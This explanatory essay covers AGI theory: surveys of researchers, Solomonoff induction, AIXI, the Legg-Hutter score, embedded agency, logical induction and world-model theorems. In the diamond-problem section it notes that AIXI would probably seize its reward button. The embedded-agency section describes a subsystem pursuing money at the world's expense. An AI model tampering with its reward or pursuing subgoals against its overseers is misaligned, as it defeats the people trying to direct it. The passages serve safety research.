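The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's best-known result, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

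The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people, because respondents to the AAAI survey could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose AI with a physical body. People who choose a topic may also have stronger views about it than those who skip it. The results date from March 2025, so "current AI approaches" meant those of early 2025 at the latest.

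The wording is also ambiguous. TechSpot reported the result as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models, but a respondent could have taken "current AI approaches" to cover much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two doubts that could explain an answer of "unlikely". A respondent might expect scaling to stop making systems more capable, or to keep doing so without ever leading to general intelligence.

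Neither of these is the same as believing that AGI needs a theory. Many people who think scaling is not enough expect the missing part to be an invention, such as a new architecture, and engineers could find one by trial and error.

| How someone expects AGI to arrive | Will scaling current approaches produce it? | Does it need a theory of intelligence first? |
|---|---|---|
| Through larger versions of current systems | Likely | No |
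| Through a new architecture found by trial and error | Unlikely | No |
| Through a design based on a new theory | Unlikely | Yes |
| Not at all | Unlikely | No opinion needed |

The 76% could include people from any of the last three rows. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, does connect the two issues. TechSpot quotes him complaining that the vast investment in scaling has come without a comparable effort to understand the systems. Of those who answered another survey question, 61.8% said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic methods, such as formal logic, for it to reason at a human level. That is an opinion about which tools to use, and people have used logic in AI since the 1950s without a theory of intelligence.

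The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Dilmegani gives the sample as 205 experts, 52 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 601 members of the public. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The system also had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks.

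The Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

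This question measures when people expect a very demanding standard to be met and recognised. Someone who thinks AGI needs a theory that will take 20 years to develop could give the same date as someone waiting for bigger computers. The panel was also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the issue, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include the results.

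*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question, which asked what percentage of the panel would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But a forecaster who is certain that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 40% chance. The 2026 question avoids this problem by asking directly for a probability, though it is still the probability that people will agree.

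O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to surveys that treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. The panel's record partly supports this objection. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI's models had solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, by the end of 2026.

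## Mathematical theory of an ideal general agent

Even if human minds are collections of tricks, an ideal mind could still have a simple definition. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but argues that mathematics can completely describe ideal rational behaviour. His theory is a solution in principle, meaning a procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Computer chess started from such a solution.

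### Perfect chess

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained how a machine could play perfectly. The machine would list every legal move, every reply, and so on until every line of play had ended. Every line ends because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then work backwards. If White has a move that leads to a forced win, White can force a win from the position before that move. Repeating this step back to the start would show whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

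A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. At a million games a second, a machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed a program that looks only a few moves ahead and gives each position a rough score, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. The program rates each move by the score after the opponent's most damaging reply. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, the program plays the first.

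Forty-seven years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It also searched ahead and scored positions, but programmers had needed several new ideas, such as methods for skipping lines of play that could not affect the choice of move.

Shannon compared chess with Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles and whoever takes the last match wins. A Nim player can work out who wins under perfect play by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are a losing position, because 01, 10 and 11 have two ones in each column. Shannon thought chess would probably never have such a formula, because its rules are too arbitrary. Both games have a solution in principle, but knowing that is not enough to tell which has a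 simple practical one.

### Unlimited computing power as a test of understanding

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that chess programmers needed something like Shannon's procedure before they could make progress. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess machine, had a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while chess moves do not. Someone who believed this had no concept of searching through possible moves, and a faster machine would not have helped. Soares concludes that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem on an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing basic concepts and is not ready to design a practical approximation.

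By this test, many problems in AI are ready for practical work. For example, if a tamper-proof box supplied pictures and scored a program's answers to questions about them, a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible explanation of the scores and keep those that fit. Soares puts most AI research, including deep learning, in this category. MIRI works on problems that nobody knows how to solve, even in principle, such as how to program a machine to make as much diamond as possible.

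Soares's precedents are Andrey Kolmogorov's formal theory of probability, Shannon's paper on chess, and the theory of computation that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. In each case theorists recognised a problem early and solved it in a form that practitioners could use later. But Soares chose these three successes to support an argument, and they are not equally good examples. Gamblers and insurers had been calculating probabilities for more than two centuries before Kolmogorov, so that theory came after much of the practice. Some practical work on chess also preceded Shannon's paper, which mentions that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine in 1914 that could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook, using explicit rules for that one ending.

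A common objection is that a theory of this kind is of limited use by itself. Engineers knew the laws of mechanics long before they could build long bridges or aircraft, but real materials and air were too complicated for them to work out everything from those laws, so they had to experiment. Those who argue that theory must come first reply that experiments are necessary both before a theory, to find the right questions, and after it, to deal with the complications. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens their claim, because if experiments can show which theory is missing, people who are building systems may find it sooner than people who are not.

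Soares also concedes that researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without probability theory, though they would have had more trouble making them reliable. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, a program used a process like natural selection to search for an electronic circuit that would oscillate. One circuit it found had no capacitors, which human designers consider essential. It used part of the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had tested their circuits only in a simulation that left out radio waves, they would not have learned that this could happen. The example is a stronger argument for needing a theory to make AI safe than for needing one to build it, because the search did find a circuit that oscillated.

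### Predicting with the shortest programs

Hutter's in-principle solution to general intelligence starts with prediction. People who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that a predictor needs more than the data. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, so a theory of prediction has to include a measure of simplicity.

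Kolmogorov complexity is one such measure. The complexity of a string of digits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

U is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program. The program p is a string of binary digits, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by such a program.

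A string's complexity depends on the reference machine. Changing machines adds at most the length of an interpreter that lets the new machine run the old machine's programs, and that length is the same for every string.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor. It considers every rule that a computer could follow, including rules that involve chance, and gives each rule h a starting weight of 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h. After each observation, it multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to that observation. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the rules' predictions.

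Suppose there were only two rules. "Toss a fair coin" takes 3 bits and starts with a weight of 1/8, while "always print 1" takes 5 bits and starts with a weight of 1/32. The coin rule has four-fifths of the total weight, so the predictor gives the first digit a 60% chance of being 1 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1). Each 1 halves the weight of the coin rule and leaves the other unchanged. After two 1s the rules have equal weight, and after five the predictor gives the next digit a 94% chance of being 1.

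The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the correct digit. If a sequence follows a fixed rule of complexity K, these errors add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). For a rule of 100 bits, the total is at most about 69.3 even if the sequence never ends, so the predictions must become nearly perfect. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance. Both results assume only that a computer could calculate the rule or the probabilities behind the sequence.

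No computer can run this predictor. Finding the shortest program for a string means knowing which programs eventually print it, but some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no procedure can always identify them. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that complexity is still "limit computable", meaning that a computer can make a series of estimates that settles on the right value, though nobody can be sure when it has settled.

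### AIXI

A predictor only has to watch, but an agent's actions affect what it will see next. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, takes turns with its environment. On each turn it chooses an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, a number that shows how well it is doing. On turn k it chooses its action by this rule:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

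The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be producing everything the agent observes. The last sum covers all the programs that fit the agent's history and would produce a particular future if the agent took a particular series of actions. A program of length ℓ(q) has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more, as in Solomonoff's method.

The square brackets contain the total reward from turn k to the agent's last turn, m. The other sums weigh this total over everything the agent might observe, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "argmax" at the front means AIXI takes the first action of the best plan. On the next turn, it repeats the whole calculation with the new information.

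AIXI has much the same form as perfect chess, except that it averages over possible worlds, whereas Shannon's machine assumes the opponent's best reply. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) draws this comparison and proposes AIXI as a "gold standard" for practical programs to approximate.

AIXI's rule also determines when to experiment. Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.3. The right one gives 0 in a world that takes 3 bits to describe, and 1 in a world that takes 5 bits. The 5-bit world has a fifth of the total weight, so the right button is worth 0.2 on average. With one turn remaining, AIXI presses the left button. With two turns remaining, it presses the right one first, because it has a one-in-five chance of getting 1 twice and can otherwise switch to the left button for 0.3. That averages 0.64 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3), compared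 with 0.6 for pressing left both times. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI explores in this way without a separate instruction to do so, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter also used these ideas to define a scale for other agents. They compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and concluded that the common element was an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent π is

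Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Deep Blue gets a very low one, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter expect that even a simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue. The weighting also avoids the "no free lunch" theorems, which apply when every environment counts equally.

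Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist gets a perfect score in one and zero in the others, while a generalist gets half the maximum in all three. Which agent ranks higher overall depends on which environments have short descriptions, and a different reference machine could reverse the ranking.

| Environment | Specialist's result | Generalist's result | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
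|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

The specialist outscores the other agent by 0.5 to 0.4375 on the first machine but loses by 0.125 to 0.4375 on the second, although neither agent has changed. The first result is awkward for a measure of general intelligence because the higher-scoring agent can do only one thing.

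### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem in 2007, but they expected the choice between simple reference machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice can almost entirely determine the scores unless the machine is restricted further.

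Leike and Hutter designed a machine that gives a very short description to a world with an unusual rule. The world behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but after a single departure it never gives any reward again. Suppose the short description leads AIXI to start out giving this world a thousand times as much weight as an ordinary one. The expected reward for departing from the policy is then at most about a thousandth of the maximum, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Even if it is in the ordinary world, it will never discover that departing would not end its rewards, because the two worlds look identical while it follows the policy. If the policy is to get only every third digit of a sequence right, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin.

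With a machine like this, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original scale. Any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective".

Solomonoff's predictor is much less vulnerable than AIXI to a badly chosen machine. The choice can cause extra errors, but the predictions don't affect the sequence, and the evidence eventually corrects them. AIXI's evidence depends on its own actions, so a bad starting assumption can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that assumption.

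Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A mathematical attempt to find one in 2010 failed. Ruling out any machine that needs a long interpreter to imitate an ordinary one would not be enough, because the machine in the example needs only about ten extra bits.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI helps. One method is to pick a possible world with probability proportional to its current weight, then act for a while as if it were the real one. However, Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a guarantee of good long-run performance has to try actions it already knows will very probably be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this type of guarantee after walking into a trap it can never leave, provided it then does as well as anyone could inside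 the trap. An engineer who wants a safe agent would need a different standard of success.

### What the score leaves out

The score ignores the computing resources an agent uses. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it performed well in enough environments, and say they "simply do not care" whether it is efficient. This position is consistent with their definition but leaves open whether efficient intelligence follows from simple principles.

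Other critics object to what the score measures. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is preferable, to justify the weights. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including one based on maximising reward, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Counting only the tasks people care about could meet some of these objections, but someone would have to choose the tasks, which Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

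### Approximations and imitations

Hutter defined a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but it is far too slow to be useful. Even this version depends on the reference machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice of machine that prevents it from taking any action. A more practical approximation, by Joel Veness and colleagues in 2011, learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error. Hutter stresses that the same program learned all of them without being given the rules. These are small games, though, and *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in intelligence.

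Another approach is to approximate only the predictor. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a program can use shorter codes for text to which it assigns a higher probability. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Around then, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people's guesses about the next character implied about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter mentioned the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. Large language models, which start out as text predictors, have since weakened that criticism.

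Researchers can also train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues to train networks on sequences from many artificial programs of limited length and running time. If each program appears in the training data in proportion to its weight in the ideal predictor, a network with the lowest possible average loss must make the same predictions as the ideal predictor. Developers could then relax the limits step by step.

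Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng calculated what happens when they come close. The extra error is small on average across all the sources, but it can be enormous in a rare one. Suppose a certain opening string appears with a probability of about one in a million. If a network guessed at random for the next 10,000 digits whenever it saw that string, it would lose at most one bit per digit, and its average loss would rise by at most about 0.01 bits. Yet in an environment that always begins with that string, the network would guess at random 10,000 times. In the worst case, the extra error grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

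Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why AI models can do very well on benchmarks but badly on unusual tasks. Developers can reduce the problem by adding training data for important rare tasks, but they have to know in advance which tasks those are. A low average loss also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations that rarely appeared in training.

*From AGI to ASI* applies the same reasoning to large language models. Training on internet text might be a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and adding planning and search might then produce something like AIXI. This is a theoretical reason to think current methods could achieve a great deal, but internet text is a very different mixture from the one used in the mathematics. The paper calls the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

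### What the theory has done in practice

The clearest claim that the theory influenced AI development comes from Soares. By MIRI's account, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Legg's doctoral thesis on machine intelligence as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. A framework for solving such problems in principle suggested that the subject was mature enough for practical work. Since Legg was one of the founders, this does not show that the theory persuaded many other people. Legg continued to work on it at DeepMind, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) Legg and Veness tried to turn the score into a usable test.

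*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, uses the score as an informal scale. AGI is roughly at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is far higher, above large groups of experts in virtually every field. For example, it would reliably do better, perhaps in a tenth of the time, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale. The paper describes its use of the score as "not literal", and its actual definitions compare machines with people.

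Solomonoff published his method in 1964 and Hutter defined AIXI in 2000, well before large language models. This order is consistent with building the theory first, but it doesn't show that the theory was necessary. *From AGI to ASI* says that Hutter's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and that nobody has derived practical algorithms from it that work at large scale.

The paper suggests a comparison with thermodynamics, which also does not provide instructions for building a modern engine. But Diesel could calculate Carnot's limit, whereas a developer cannot calculate the score of AIXI or of a language model, and so cannot use the theory to find out how much the model could still improve.

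## Mathematical theory of limited agents inside the world they model

AIXI acts on its world from outside, is bigger than that world, and knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A robot is a small part of its world, runs on the same physics as everything else, and doesn't have time to finish most of the calculations that would help it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls something in this position an embedded agent, and argues that researchers do not know how such an agent should reason, even in theory. Much of the early work on this question came from MIRI, which aimed to make AI safe, not to build it sooner.

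### The diamond problem

Nate Soares's main example, in MIRI's account of its approach, is a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet and some robotic factories. Its one goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares argues that nobody could write a program to do this, even with all that computing power.

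The program would have to model the world, predict the result of each possible plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. AIXI models the world with programs but uses only the rewards they predict, so it never examines their variables. An amount of diamond is not a reward signal, so a diamond maximizer would have to find the carbon atoms inside each model, and nothing in an arbitrary program shows which of its variables stand for carbon.

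A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the computer did something that seemed useful for making diamond. AIXI can handle that version of the problem, but the plan with the most reward would probably be to seize the button.

Labelling the carbon atoms would help only until the computer learned more physics. Suppose its goal is to maximise the number of objects of type "carbon atom" that have four bonds to others of the same type. It then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and switches to a more accurate model with no "carbon atom" type, so every plan scores zero. A chemist would treat any nucleus with six protons as carbon, but nobody has a general procedure for this kind of translation. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem an ontological crisis. They suggest that people can keep their values through such changes because people value things like tables and friends, which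 they do not define in terms of particles.

Part of this looks easier now than when Soares wrote. A language model can explain what diamond is, so training can produce the concept without anyone programming it. A developer would still have to find that concept inside the network, attach a goal to it, and make sure that the plan with the highest score produced real diamond.

### Four problems for embedded agents

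Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four overlapping problems. The first is decision theory. AIXI can compare the results of its possible actions because it is outside the world, like someone playing a video game. An embedded agent's choice is part of the world, and an agent that knows itself well enough may be able to predict its own choice.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It can end up with the $5 because of the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If a proof of this statement exists, the agent will find it and take the $5. The statement is then true, because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true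 whenever A is false. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove this from its own program. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Another puzzle involves keeping secrets. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who then gives a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents each time. Under updateless decision theory, Alice keeps her card hidden, because she follows the policy that would have looked best before she saw it. However, the theory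 assumes that her earlier self could foresee every situation, which a small agent in a large world cannot do.

The second problem is how to model a world that is too big for the agent to represent in full. Standard probabilistic reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and assumes that the real one is on the list. If it isn't, the agent's beliefs may never settle. For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin comes up heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, ten more heads than tails make the odds 1,024 to 1. A fair coin will eventually reverse any such lead, so the agent will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

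The remaining problems are about trust. In robust delegation, an agent builds a more intelligent successor and needs it to respect goals that the first agent may be unable to state properly. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within a single agent. An agent trying to save the world might create a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and that subsystem might prefer plans that make money but ruin the world. Such conflict can arise by accident when an agent searches through a large set of programs, because some of those programs may have goals of their own.

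*Embedded Agency* is mostly a list of questions. It seeks the kind of understanding of embedded agents that AIXI provides for agents outside the world, but does not yet have a comparable definition. It anticipates the objection that nobody would ever run these idealised programs, and answers that the purpose is to understand something that will also matter in programs people do run.

### Being unsure about logic

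Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An ideal reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

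*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that considers a statement 75% likely must buy and sell shares in it at 75 cents. Each day traders see the prices and place orders, while a slow process keeps publishing proofs. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, although *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

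Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never had more than $50 at risk, and from then on it is certain to gain 50 cents a day. No trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk against a logical inductor, so the inductor has to raise the price towards $1. The same reasoning applies to less obvious patterns. If about a tenth of π's digits are 7s and no efficient method predicts them any better, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents for large n. A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before it has the proofs.

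Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day looks for prices at which that trader would make no trades. A self-referential statement such as "My price is below 50 cents" could make this impossible. The statement is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, but false and worth selling otherwise, so a trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. The definition of a logical inductor therefore requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices, so that at some price between buying and selling the trader does neither.

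The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In principle, it solves a problem that AIXI avoids by knowing every consequence of its beliefs.

### Concepts that different minds must share

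Two agents can make the same predictions with very different ideas about what lies behind them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are certain to translate into the other's. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable of their own. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if

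P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Anyone can measure it in either of two well-separated regions, and once they know it, the movements of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

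If Λ is a natural latent, Bob can work it out from any variable of his own that also explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Such a variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of that information. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. Alice can be sure of a translation only if Bob could work out Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because his variable might be a complete description of either one.

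The theorem still works when its conditions are only roughly true. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will almost certainly come up more often in both batches. The bias explains the connection between the batches, so it should nearly determine the majority result. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that if every bias is equally likely, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

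This result could solve part of the diamond problem. If "carbon" is a natural latent over some parts of the world, any later theory that fully explains the connection between those parts will contain enough information to recover it. But the theorem doesn't show where in the new theory to find it. Natural latents also don't always exist. For example, the heights of fathers and sons are related, but no useful quantity can be determined exactly from either height alone. It is unclear whether concepts such as fairness or harm correspond to natural latents, as temperature does.

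### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour does not need one, because the world is its own best model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions after someone changes its environment, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. The agent knows about the change but cannot retrain. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy. The paper assumes that the regret stays below some limit δ for every change in a large family, which includes random mixtures of changes to any variable in the environment. It proves that an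 approximate causal model, which describes how each variable would respond if someone intervened on the others, can then be recovered from the agent's decisions. For small δ, the errors in the model grow in proportion to δ.

The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lawn is wet. A tester turns on the sprinkler with probability q and otherwise dries the lawn. If the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time, the chance of a wet lawn is 0.8q, and a perfect agent switches its guess from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 0.625. A tester who sees the switch there can recover the 80% by dividing 0.5 by 0.625. Richens and Everitt tested a method of this kind on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it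 does not apply to most of what a robot does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped that restriction and studied agents that pursue new goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. A goal can have up to n steps. The agent has to achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, a tester can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

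√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. The tester asks the robot to push the door 100 times and to commit, by its first action, to it opening either at most k times or more than k times. As k increases, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about k = 30, from which the tester can infer the 30% probability. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not have to learn any of these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure could extract them from its choices.

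Experiments tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents did not meet the theorem's main assumption, because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell at about the predicted rate as the goals got longer.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent must now achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin could achieve half without revealing anything. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The tester defines the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without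 knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly.

These theorems show that a general agent must have learned how its world works, but the people who train it may know nothing about that. The theorems don't specify an architecture, data or a learning rule. They also don't show that the agent uses its model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in that model. Richens and colleagues conclude that developers may as well build models explicitly, since their agents will have to learn them anyway. Many researchers now do this, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

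Richens and colleagues also hope that people could extract a capable system's world model and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. But their method assumes that the tester already has a list of the world's states, so it doesn't help a tester work out which parts of an unfamiliar model represent carbon atoms. It can also miss rare events, because an imperfect agent does not have to learn very small probabilities.

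### The safety case and its critics

MIRI considers extensive testing essential but not sufficient, because a powerful search may find solutions that nobody thought to test for, such as the circuit that used part of its board as a radio. If one failure could be catastrophic, developers need to understand how the search works and why it should produce only acceptable plans. MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Each problem also had to be tractable, likely to be neglected by ordinary AI research, and unsafe for developers to hand over to an AI.

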